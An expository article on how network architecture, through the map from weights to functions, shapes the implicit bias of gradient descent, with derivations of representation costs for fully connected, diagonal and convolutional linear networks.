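# Architecture and the inductive bias of neural networks: how the map from weights to functions steers gradient descent

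## What is the claim, and which older view does it oppose?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of simple units and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed activation function to the sum z. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Training changes only the weights. The architecture is the part that stays fixed, which consists of the number of layers, the connections between units, the rules that force some connections to share a weight, and the activation function.

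A network has a list w of p weights, and its output on the input x is f(w, x). Each setting of w yields one function of x, and the rule that assigns functions to settings is the parameter-to-function map, F. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) defines an architecture as a differentiable map of this kind. F maps parameter space, the set of all weight settings, to function space, the set of all functions the network can compute. F is not one-to-one. Swapping two units of a layer together with their connections doesn't change the function. In a ReLU network, neither does doubling the weights entering a unit and halving the weights leaving it. The same function can therefore have small weights in one setting and very large weights in another.

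Training also needs a measure of error. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, the training loss L(w) is the average over the examples of some penalty for the mismatch between f(w, xᵢ) and yᵢ, for instance the squared difference. Gradient descent starts at an initial setting w₀ and repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

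where η is the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

### Many functions fit the same data

Fitting n examples exactly imposes n equations on p weights. If p is much larger than n, there are usually infinitely many solutions. For example, the model f(w, x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the single example x = (2, 1) with answer 5 whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. The weights (2, 1), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) all satisfy this equation, but on the new input (0, 1) they predict 1, 5 and 0.

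An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights, or a function, that fits every training example exactly. When there are several, the data alone do not determine which one a learning method reaches. Whatever else determines the choice is the method's inductive bias. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from training, without any penalty in the objective.

Every learning method needs a bias, as the "no free lunch" theorem shows. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), a set of notes on lectures by Nathan Srebro, states the theorem precisely. For any learning rule that sees m examples with two possible labels, there is a source of data that some function labels without error, but on which the rule's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. On inputs it has not seen,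 the rule does no better there than guessing. The disagreement is over where the bias of neural networks comes from.

### The classical answer: a small class of functions

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from samples, attributes inductive bias to the functions an architecture cannot compute. The functions it can compute, for some setting of its weights, form a class, and the breadth of this class is the architecture's expressivity. Training picks the function in the class with the lowest training error. Whether that function does well on new data depends on the capacity of the class. For two-label problems, capacity is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in the plane in all eight ways, provided they do not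 lie in a row, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is three.

The guarantee that follows has the form

error on new data ≤ error of the best function in the class + a term of order √(capacity / n).

The reasoning behind it is intuitive. A class of functions that can reproduce any labelling of n points will fit them perfectly whatever the labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the function has captured a real pattern. If the class can reproduce only a few labellings, a good fit would be unlikely unless the function had captured such a pattern.

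Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that the guarantee depends on the class rather than on its individual functions, so it holds equally for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. Capacity is also not the same as the number of parameters, since the family sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. In ordinary networks, however, capacity does grow with the number of weights, so the classical view advised choosing an architecture large enough to contain a good function but small enough for the available data.

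On this view, a convolutional network, the standard design for images, needs fewer examples than a fully connected network because it has fewer functions to choose among. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes making a convolutional network from a fully connected one by deleting many of the weights and forcing others to be equal, so that the network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

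### Large networks do not form a small class

The universal approximation theorem posed an early difficulty for the classical view. By this theorem, a network with a single hidden layer and almost any activation function can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as desired, given enough units. A defender of the classical view could answer that the number of units needed may be exponential in the number of inputs and that nobody builds networks that large.

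*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) removed most of the reassurance that answer offered. A network defeats the classical guarantee if it can fit every labelling of the training set, even if it cannot approximate every function everywhere. A two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to do this for any n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction uses a direction a along which the points project to n different numbers, sorted in increasing order. Each of n hidden units computes max(0, ⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ), where ⟨a, x⟩ is the inner product and the threshold bⱼ lies just below the j-th number. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and so on, so one can set the output weights one after another to match any targets. The direction takes d weights, the thresholds n, and the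 output another n.

Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that ordinary training finds such fits too. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained standard networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about 1.28 million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 results below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay, which is an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weight vector.

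| Architecture | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

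The results in the table contradict the capacity explanation. The class of functions is the same for true and random labels, yet the small Inception network's accuracy drops by about 14 points from training to test data with true labels and by about 90 with random labels, where its test accuracy is at chance. No quantity that depends only on the class can account for both. Nor can the difference be explained by a low effective capacity, with training reaching only a small part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if this part were small in the classical sense, random labels would have produced a high training error, and they did not. The usual regularisers do not save the explanation either, since adding weight decay to the small Inception network only raised its test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%.

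All four architectures have between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, fit the real data perfectly, and can fit noise. Their test accuracies still range from 50% to 86%, and the network with the most weights comes third. Something about the architecture other than its ability to fit the training set must therefore matter a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the Inception network also used a larger initial step size and normalised its layers. However, removing the normalisation lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points, so most of the difference remains.

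Researchers disagree about how much of learning theory fails along with VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a moderate position: bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and useful ones must bring in margins, norms, compression, priors or the behaviour of the algorithm. Wilson goes further and denies that the results ever called for new theory. In some older bounds, the penalty depends on log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a probability assigned to the function h before seeing the data, and not on the number of other functions in the class. These bounds give informative guarantees even for models with billions of weights, provided the trained model compresses well. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data also have high prior probability, which is an assumption about the problem and needs its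 own defence. Both positions hold that generalisation depends on the order of preference among functions that fit the data, and that the size of the class does not settle it.

This history concerns networks with more weights than training examples, but large language models often have fewer. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the random-label test, training transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on random bit strings. They found that the models could memorise at most roughly 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but one model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, around 7 terabytes. That model could not interpolate its training data by memorising it, so arguments about interpolating solutions apply to it only by analogy.

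### The size of the weights

A correction to the classical view is older than the random-label experiment by twenty years. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…*, noted that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, so that VC bounds looked loose. Bartlett studied networks of sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth and bounded function of the weighted sum, and limited the absolute values of the weights at each unit to a total of at most A. The gap between the error on new data and an estimate from the training set then shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

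(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log d / n)

for a network of depth ℓ with d inputs, c being a constant. The number of units does not appear. A network may be as wide as one likes if its weights stay small. The bound grows very fast with depth, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not cover ReLU networks, so its value lies more in the change of yardstick than in its numbers.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, then found the pattern one would expect from such a measure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer needed only 32 hidden units to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as more units were added, even without an explicit penalty, although on the classical view the extra units should have made overfitting worse. It also fell in a related test with five per cent of the labels corrupted. Neyshabur and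 colleagues conjectured that the optimisation steers towards solutions with a small norm, and that extra units help because they make solutions with an even smaller norm available.

The weight norm, the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the vector of all weights, is a property of the weights, but prediction depends on the function they define. To work out what a small norm implies about that function, we need F, the map from weights to functions.

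### The claim

In his lectures, Srebro supposes that the network is large enough to compute any function that matters. Minimising the training error over all functions is then trivial, because a function can memorise the examples and output zero everywhere else. Gradient descent does more than memorise because it ends at an interpolating solution that is, roughly, close to its starting point, and which functions count as close depends on how weights translate into functions. Gerbelot and colleagues accordingly argue that the architecture matters "because it determines the mapping from parameter space to function space", and reject the idea that it matters by limiting the available functions.

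They rank three contributors to the implicit bias. The architecture comes first, through F. The geometry of the local search in parameter space, meaning which changes to the weights count as small, comes second. Gradient descent measures a step by its Euclidean length, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, corresponds to measuring it by the sum of absolute values. In the two-weight example, coordinate descent would raise only the first weight, which is more effective, and stop at (2.5, 0). Choices such as the initialisation, the step size and the number of examples per step matter least but are still relevant.

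This ranking is a judgement that Gerbelot and colleagues draw from the few cases they can analyse, mostly linear models and very wide networks with one hidden layer. They offer no common unit for measuring the three. The ranking also depends on what one varies. When F is fixed, as in the two-weight example, the choice of optimiser accounts for the whole difference between solutions, as they acknowledge in the lectures. Their claim is that, across the architectures people might use, changing F affects the outcome more than changing the optimiser does.

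The claim gives the weight norm, or something like it, a role in every architecture. In parameter space, the preference is simple and much the same everywhere, for small weights over large ones. But a preference common to all architectures cannot explain why two of them, trained alike on the same data, learn different functions. The differences must come from F, the map from weights to functions, because a function that one architecture computes with small weights may require large ones in another. The smallest squared weight norm with which an architecture can compute a function is called the function's representation cost. Gerbelot and colleagues answer "both yes and no" to the question of whether everything then reduces to the ℓ2 norm plus the architecture, since the reduction holds for some models in the limit of long training and fails for others.

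### Why gradient descent finds small weights in a linear model

In one case the preference for small weights is a theorem with a short proof. Let the model be f(w, x) = ⟨w, x⟩, with d weights and n < d examples. Put the inputs into a matrix X, one per row, assume that the rows are linearly independent, and collect the answers in a vector y. The squared loss and its gradient are

L(w) = (1/2n) ‖Xw − y‖²,  ∇L(w) = (1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y).

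The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with the current errors as coefficients. If gradient descent starts at w₀ = 0, each step adds another such sum, so wₜ = Xᵀαₜ for some vector αₜ of n numbers. Although there are d weights to adjust, the weight vector always stays in the n-dimensional subspace that the training inputs span.

The loss is convex and its minimum is zero, so with a small enough step size gradient descent converges to a point w* with Xw* = y. This point also has the form Xᵀα. Putting the two facts together gives XXᵀα = y, an equation with exactly one solution, and therefore

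w* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Now compare w* with any other interpolating solution w′. The difference v = w′ − w* satisfies Xv = 0, and so ⟨w*, v⟩ = αᵀXv = 0. The two vectors are at right angles, and Pythagoras gives

‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖².

Gradient descent from zero ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, although the loss contains no norm term. In the example with x = (2, 1) and answer 5, each step is a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent stops at w = (2, 1), which has squared norm 5. The alternatives (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) have squared norms of 6.25 and 25. From a different starting point w₀, the same argument applies to w − w₀, so gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution nearest to w₀.

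The proof depends on the output being linear in the weights, which makes the gradient of f(w, xᵢ) with respect to w equal to xᵢ for every w. If the architecture instead builds the coefficients of the linear function from products of weights, that gradient changes during training, and the coefficients need not stay in the span of the data.

A smaller norm also doesn't guarantee a lower test error when the representation changes. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for α, in its kernel form, on MNIST. With raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through a fixed wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. They took this as a sign that the minimum norm explains only a small part of generalisation. The result also fits the claim rather well, because the transform alters the map from weights to functions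 of the image, and norms before and after such a change measure different things. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that one would have to explain why low-norm functions are good in a particular parametrisation, so the parametrisation is itself part of the inductive bias.

Classification needs a different statement. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and some w separates the data, meaning that yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ > 0 for every example. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)), is never exactly zero, and scaling up a separating w always lowers it. The weights therefore grow without limit, and there is no final norm to speak of. But the predicted label depends only on the direction of w, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges, for a small enough step size, to that of

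ŵ = the shortest w with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for all i.

This is the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance by which the least confidently classified training example lies on the correct side of the boundary. For ŵ it equals 1/‖ŵ‖, so the shortest vector that meets the constraints has the widest margin. Unlike in least squares, the starting point does not affect the limit. Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but for almost all data sets the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. The margin can therefore keep widening long after the network classifies every training example correctly, but halving the remaining error takes roughly the square of the number of steps, such as a million instead of a thousand.

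## Why does the same weight norm favour different functions in different linear networks?

In a plain linear model, the weights are the coefficients of the function, so a preference for small weight norms is a direct preference for functions with small coefficients. In a linear network with several layers, each coefficient is a product of weights or a sum of such products, so the same preference favours functions with a low representation cost, which is the smallest weight norm that lets the network represent the function.

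In symbols, the representation cost of a function g in an architecture with the map F is

R(g) = min ‖w‖² subject to F(w) = g.

Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, show that weight decay amounts to a penalty of R on functions. Training with weight decay minimises loss(F(w)) + λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This minimisation splits into an inner and an outer stage. The inner stage holds the function g fixed and finds the shortest w that computes it. The loss depends on w only through g, so it stays constant during the inner stage, and the penalty comes out as λR(g). The outer stage then looks for the function that minimises

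loss(g) + λR(g).

Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, extend this construction to any model with parameters, whether or not it is a linear network, and to any penalty on those parameters. They have to account for functions that a model can approximate as closely as one likes but never compute exactly. The networks below can compute every linear function, so this complication does not arise.

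If the fit has to be exact, only the order in which R ranks the functions matters. When one architecture's R is an increasing function of another's, the same interpolating solution minimises both. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the two as the same complexity measure.

### Three networks, one class of functions

Take an input x of d numbers, a single output and L layers of weights, with no activation function anywhere. The output is then ⟨β, x⟩ for some vector β of d coefficients, and F maps the weights to β. Three ways of wiring such a network are:

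- Fully connected. Every unit takes a weighted sum of all units in the layer before, so β = W₁W₂⋯W_{L−1}w_L, a product of matrices and a final vector.
- Diagonal. Each hidden layer has d units, and unit j receives only the output of unit j in the layer before. The last layer adds everything up. Each coefficient is a product of L weights, βⱼ = w₁[j]·w₂[j]⋯w_L[j].
- Convolutional, with full width. Each hidden layer has d units and one list of d weights, the filter, which slides along the layer before. Unit j computes (1/√d) Σₖ w[k]·h[j+k], where h is the output of the previous layer and positions past the end wrap round to the beginning. The last layer is an ordinary weighted sum.

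A diagonal network would not be used to solve a practical problem, but it is the easiest of the three to analyse, and the analysis of the convolutional network relies on it.

All three can compute every linear function of x, because the hidden layers can pass the input through unchanged and the last layer can hold β. Without activation functions they can compute nothing else. Their VC dimensions are therefore identical, so the classical theory does not distinguish between them. Comparing linear networks isolates differences in the weight norm each function requires, whereas the convolutional and fully connected networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison also differed in which functions they could compute.

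### Deriving the costs

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out R for all three. Each derivation rests on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For non-negative numbers a₁, …, a_L,

a₁ + … + a_L ≥ L·(a₁⋯a_L)^(1/L),

with equality exactly when all the numbers are the same.

Consider first a single coefficient b that is a product of L weights. Applying the inequality to their squares gives

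w₁² + … + w_L² ≥ L|b|^(2/L),

and the bound holds with equality when all the weights have the same size. For b = 8 and three layers, the weights (2, 2, 2) have squared norm 12, while (8, 1, 1) compute the same product with squared norm 66.

A diagonal network consists of d such products side by side, with no weights in common, so its cost is the sum

R(β) = L·Σⱼ|βⱼ|^(2/L).

At depth two this is 2‖β‖₁, twice the sum of absolute values.

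In a fully connected network, the length of a matrix product is at most the product of the lengths, if the length of a matrix means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hence ‖β‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖⋯‖w_L‖, and the inequality of means gives

‖W₁‖² + … + ‖w_L‖² ≥ L·(‖W₁‖⋯‖w_L‖)^(2/L) ≥ L‖β‖₂^(2/L).

A network that uses only one unit in each hidden layer reaches this bound. Its first-layer weights point in the direction of β, each later layer has a single nonzero weight, and every layer has norm ‖β‖₂^(1/L). The minimum squared weight norm needed to represent β is therefore exactly L‖β‖₂^(2/L). This increases with ‖β‖₂ at every depth, so with one output, minimum weight norm orders linear functions the same way in a deep fully connected network as in the plain linear model.

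For the diagonal network, depth does change the ranking. Compare two vectors of Euclidean length 1 in 100 dimensions: a spike, with one coefficient of 1 and the rest zero, and a flat vector, with 100 coefficients of 0.1. In a fully connected network, both require the same minimum squared weight norm. In a diagonal network of depth two, the minimum is 2 for the spike and 20 for the flat vector, and at depth three it is 3 and about 65. Each added layer increases the relative norm needed to spread the same length over many coefficients. In the limit of great depth, |βⱼ|^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero coefficient, however small, so R(β)/L approaches the number of nonzero coefficients.

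### Why convolution becomes diagonal

The Fourier transform describes a list of d numbers by the waves it contains instead of by its value at each position. A wave of frequency m, on d positions arranged in a circle, has the value e^(2πimj/d) at position j, where i is the imaginary unit. If this wave enters a convolutional layer with filter w, unit j computes

(1/√d) Σₖ w[k]·e^(2πim(j+k)/d) = e^(2πimj/d) · (1/√d) Σₖ w[k]·e^(2πimk/d).

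The output is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on j, because sliding a wave along the circle only changes its phase. Up to complex conjugation, this number is the filter's Fourier coefficient ŵ[m]. A convolutional layer can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift each wave, but it cannot turn one frequency into another.

Every input is a sum of d such waves. In Fourier coefficients the convolutional network is therefore a diagonal network, with

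β̂[m] = ŵ₁[m]·ŵ₂[m]⋯ŵ_L[m].

The Fourier transform, scaled by 1/√d, also preserves Euclidean length, so the squared norm of the weights is the same in both descriptions. The inequality of means, applied to each frequency separately, now gives

R(β) = L·Σₘ|β̂[m]|^(2/L).

The weights are real numbers, so their coefficients at frequencies m and d − m must be complex conjugates. The setting with the smallest weight norm satisfies this condition because the coefficients of β at those two frequencies have equal size.

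The convolutional network reverses the diagonal network's ranking of the spike and the flat vector. At depth two, the flat vector needs a squared weight norm of 2 because it is a single wave of frequency zero, while the spike needs 20 because it contains all 100 frequencies in equal amounts. In the diagonal network these two values are swapped. The fully connected network needs the same norm for both because Euclidean length is the same along any set of perpendicular axes. The wiring of the other two networks singles out particular axes, positions in the diagonal network and frequencies in the convolutional one, so among vectors of equal length, those that use few of these axes need a smaller weight norm.

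### A worked example

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 2, and each network has two layers. An exact fit requires

β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

In the fully connected network, the smallest squared weight norm that can produce β is 2‖β‖₂, so the fit with the smallest weight norm is the shortest vector on this line. That vector is (0.4, 0.8), the multiple of x that fits, since 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.

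In the diagonal network, the smallest squared weight norm that produces (β₁, β₂) is 2(|β₁| + |β₂|). Substituting β₁ = 2 − 2β₂ makes |β₁| + |β₂| equal to 2 − 3β₂ when β₂ is negative, 2 − β₂ when it is between 0 and 1, and 3β₂ − 2 when it is above 1. The sum is smallest at β₂ = 1, so the minimum-norm fit is (0, 1). This fit uses only the second input because that input is twice as large, so each unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of β₁.

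For the convolutional network, the two Fourier coefficients are (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and (β₁ − β₂)/√2. Let s = β₁ + β₂ and t = β₁ − β₂. The smallest squared weight norm that produces β is then √2(|s| + |t|), and the fitting condition becomes 1.5s − 0.5t = 2. A unit of s contributes three times as much to the output as a unit of t, but adds the same amount to the squared norm. The fit with the smallest norm therefore has t = 0 and s = 4/3, which gives β = (2/3, 2/3).

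| Function β | Cost, fully connected | Cost, diagonal | Cost, convolutional | Output on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 1.79 | 2.40 | 2.26 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 1.89 | 2.67 | 1.89 | 0.67 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because scaling the convolution differently would multiply every value in its column by a constant. The smallest value in each column belongs to a different function, and the three functions give different outputs on new inputs.

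Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, trained all three networks on this example, with target 1 instead of 2, which halves each solution. The networks started from the same coefficients β, in four random directions and at three scales, and took 5,000 small steps of gradient descent without weight decay. From the smallest initial weights, they ended close to (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33) respectively, as expected from minimising the weight norm in each network. With larger initial weights, the result depended more on the starting point.

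### The theorems on gradient descent

Gunasekar and colleagues proved results of this kind for classification of separable data, again without any penalty in the objective. The loss on an example is exp(−y⟨β, x⟩), and as with the logistic loss, only the direction of β has a limit. For almost all separable data sets and almost all initial weights, they find the following:

- In a fully connected network of any depth, β converges in direction to the minimiser of ‖β‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for all i. This is the ordinary maximum-margin separator, the same limit as for the plain linear model.
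- In a convolutional network of depth two, the limit minimises ‖β̂‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients, under the same constraints.
- In a convolutional network of depth L > 2, the limit is a stationary point of the corresponding problem with (Σₘ|β̂[m]|^(2/L))^(L/2) as the objective.

Gunasekar and colleagues make the strong assumption that training succeeds and converges, and then identify its limit. Specifically, they assume that the training loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a separator with positive margin, and that the gradient with respect to β also converges in direction. The convolutional results also need the phases of the Fourier coefficients to converge and the step sizes to be small enough.

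A stationary point is one from which no small permitted move lowers the objective to first order, and it may be far from the minimum. Consider a diagonal network with the single example x = (1, 2) and label +1, which gives the constraint β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1. At depth three, the separator (0, 0.5) minimises the objective, with a value of 3·0.5^(2/3) ≈ 1.89, while (1, 0) has a value of 3. Yet moving from (1, 0) to (1 − 2ε, ε), for small ε, lowers the first coefficient's term by an amount proportional to ε and raises the second's by 3ε^(2/3), which is much more. So (1, 0) is a local minimum, and a guarantee of stationarity doesn't exclude it. At depth two, the same move lowers the first term by 4ε and raises the second by only 2ε, so the objective falls. The objective is convex at this depth, and every stationary point is a global minimum.

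The proof has to take care over which space the stationary point is in. For any network whose coefficients are homogeneous polynomials of the weights, Gunasekar and colleagues show, under similar assumptions, that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of

min ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ⟨F(w), xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for all i.

Here, a network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L, so requiring a margin of 10 instead of 1 does not change the direction. This general result does not by itself identify the function. Suppose both layers of the two-layer diagonal network in the last example have weights (1, 0), so that β = (1, 0). Raising the two zero weights to a small δ changes β₂ by only δ², so nothing improves to first order and these weights are a stationary point in parameter space. But the previous paragraph showed that, at depth two, β = (1, 0) is not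 stationary in function space. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore proved the convolutional results directly in terms of β.

Later work removed some of the assumptions. Yun and colleagues analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and proved that the loss reaches zero in diagonal and full-width convolutional networks if the initial weights meet a condition that one can check in advance. They still assume that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. In the version published in 2021, they claimed to have removed this assumption too, but they later withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof. The assumption is unnecessary for fully connected networks.

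Training can also take a long time to approach the limit. Yun and colleagues ran a classification version of their example with two training points for two million steps, until the loss was around 10⁻⁵ or lower. The coefficients still depended visibly on the initial weights, although in the limit they should not. With squared loss the dependence never disappears entirely, and for deep diagonal networks even the limit differs from what the representation cost predicts. From very small initial weights of a particular form, training leads to a weighted ℓ1 solution at every depth, whereas the representation cost predicts stronger sparsity as depth increases.

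### Kernel size and channels

Practical convolutional networks use many filters in parallel, each much shorter than the input. The length of a filter is the kernel size K, and the number of filters is the number of output channels C. In *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021) computed how K and C affect the smallest weight norm with which a two-layer linear network can represent a given function.

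With K = 1 the filter is one number u, and the last layer is a vector v. The coefficients are β = uv/√d, and by the inequality of means the smallest squared weight norm that gives β is 2√d·‖β‖₂. The weight norm therefore orders functions the same way in a convolutional network with kernel size 1 as in a fully connected one. With K = d the smallest squared weight norm is 2‖β̂‖₁, as before. In the worked example, where d = 2, shortening the filter from two weights to one changes the fit with the smallest weight norm from (2/3, 2/3) to (0.4, 0.8), although the network can still compute every linear function.

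Between these extremes the cost has no such simple form. A filter (a, b) of length 1 has Fourier coefficients with |ŵ[m]|² = (1 + α·cos(2πm/d))/d, where α = 2ab. The last layer has to make up the rest of each β̂[m]. For K = 2 this gives

R(β) = 2√d · √(min over α of Σₘ |β̂[m]|² / (1 + α·cos(2πm/d))),

with α between −1 and 1. A positive α makes slow waves cheap and fast ones expensive, and a negative α does the opposite. A filter with two weights can only tilt the whole range of frequencies one way or the other. It takes a long filter to pick out a single frequency. Yun and colleagues found the same pattern in the training of such networks on one example. The learned β is a blurred copy of the input if the input resembles itself shifted by one position, and a sharpened copy if it is negatively correlated with its shifted self.

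For any K, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that

2√(d/K)·‖β‖₂ ≤ R(β) ≤ 2√d·‖β‖₂.

A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so the penalty on a function stays within a factor of three of the penalty in a fully connected network, whatever the size of the image. This limits what the theorem on full-width convolutions can explain about practice, at least for two layers. The strong preference for few frequencies comes with filters about as long as the input, which hardly any image network has. Gunasekar and colleagues don't expect exactly the same bias in networks with short filters, pooling and nonlinear activations, but they do expect a related one.

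If the input has a single channel, as a grey-scale image does, the smallest weight norm that can produce a given β does not depend on the number of channels in the network, even though eight filters have eight times as many weights as one. The proof uses the fact that for any two filters a and b of length K, there is a filter c of the same length with a⋆a + b⋆b = c⋆c, where ⋆ stands for convolution. When the norm is smallest, the filters affect β only through such sums, so one channel can replace two without increasing the norm. Extra channels in this linear network therefore cannot help in the way that Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured for extra hidden units.

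Jagadeesan and colleagues checked the prediction by training on 128 images of the digits 0 and 1. In linear networks, both the squared weight norm and the learned coefficients were nearly the same with one, two, four and eight channels. When they added ReLU activations, which the theory does not cover, the squared norm still varied by no more than one per cent across the numbers of channels for each kernel size. It was about 10.6 with 1 × 1 kernels, 4.9 with 3 × 3 and 3.9 with 8 × 8. The ReLU result is weaker than the linear one because networks with equal norms may have learned different functions.

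For colour images, which have three input channels, the number of output channels, C, does matter up to a point. A network with too few can't compute every linear function. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the smallest weight norm that can represent a given function stops changing once C is at least K times the number of input channels, and they conjecture that C equal to the number of input channels is enough. On CIFAR-10 images, networks with fewer than three output channels behaved differently from the rest, and channels beyond the third made no difference.

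### Several outputs

In a fully connected network with one output, depth made no difference to the ranking, but with several outputs it does. The coefficients then form a matrix β with one row per output. Any matrix is a sum of parts, each of which takes the component of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number σ, called a singular value, and places the result along one direction of the output. The input directions of different parts are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions, and the number of parts is the rank of the matrix.

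If the hidden layers are wide enough, a fully connected network can assign each part a chain of units of its own. By the inequality of means, a chain with overall strength σ costs Lσ^(2/L). The whole matrix therefore costs at most

R(β) = L·Σᵢσᵢ^(2/L),

and Dai and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is cheaper. At depth two this is twice the sum of the singular values, which mathematicians call the nuclear norm. At greater depth it is a power of the Schatten 2/L quasi-norm, the same formula that applied to the coefficients of a diagonal network, now applied to singular values. A matrix with a single row has only one singular value, ‖β‖₂, which explains why depth had no effect on the ranking before.

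With two inputs and two outputs, one linear function copies each input to its own output, and another copies the first input to both outputs. Both matrices have a sum of squared entries of 2, so the weight norm favours neither in a linear model with one layer of weights. The first matrix has singular values 1 and 1, and the second has only one nonzero singular value, √2. Their representation costs are 4 and 2.83 at depth two, and 6 and 3.78 at depth three. Deeper fully connected networks increasingly favour functions whose outputs all depend on the same few directions in the input. Gunasekar and colleagues had suspected such an effect of depth. The formula establishes it for the representation cost, and so for training with weight decay, but doesn't show whether gradient descent without a penalty reaches the minimum.

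In a diagonal network with L layers and several outputs, the smallest squared weight norm that can produce β is L times a sum over the inputs, where each input contributes the length of its column in β, raised to the power 2/L. In a convolutional network with full-width filters, frequencies take the place of inputs. A small norm therefore favours using few inputs or few frequencies across all the outputs, and if one output already uses an input, using it for the others adds less to the norm.

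### Which preferences can wiring produce?

Dai and colleagues show that designing a linear network can produce only some preferences among functions. They consider networks in which every path from input to output has the same length and no two connections share a weight. Such a network can rank functions by the ℓp quantity (Σⱼ|βⱼ|^p)^(1/p) if and only if 2/p is a whole number, so p can be 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, but nothing between 1 and 2. No network of this kind can reproduce the elastic net, a popular penalty in statistics that adds an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 term, although more general homogeneous formulas for β in terms of w can.

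Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, are not homogeneous, so how the weight norm ranks functions depends on their scale. The smallest squared norm needed to represent a function approaches that of the shallowest part of the network for small functions and that of the deepest part for large ones. The simplest example is a coefficient b = u + v₁v₂, which combines a direct path of one weight with a longer path of two. The direct path contributes u² to the squared norm, and the longer path contributes at least 2|v₁v₂|. Up to |b| = 1, the squared norm is smallest when only the direct path is used, and it equals b². Beyond that, the longer path should carry the excess, and the minimum is 2|b| − 1. The norm therefore favours an even spread among small coefficients, as it does in a fully connected network, while among large coefficients the network behaves more like a diagonal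 network of depth two.

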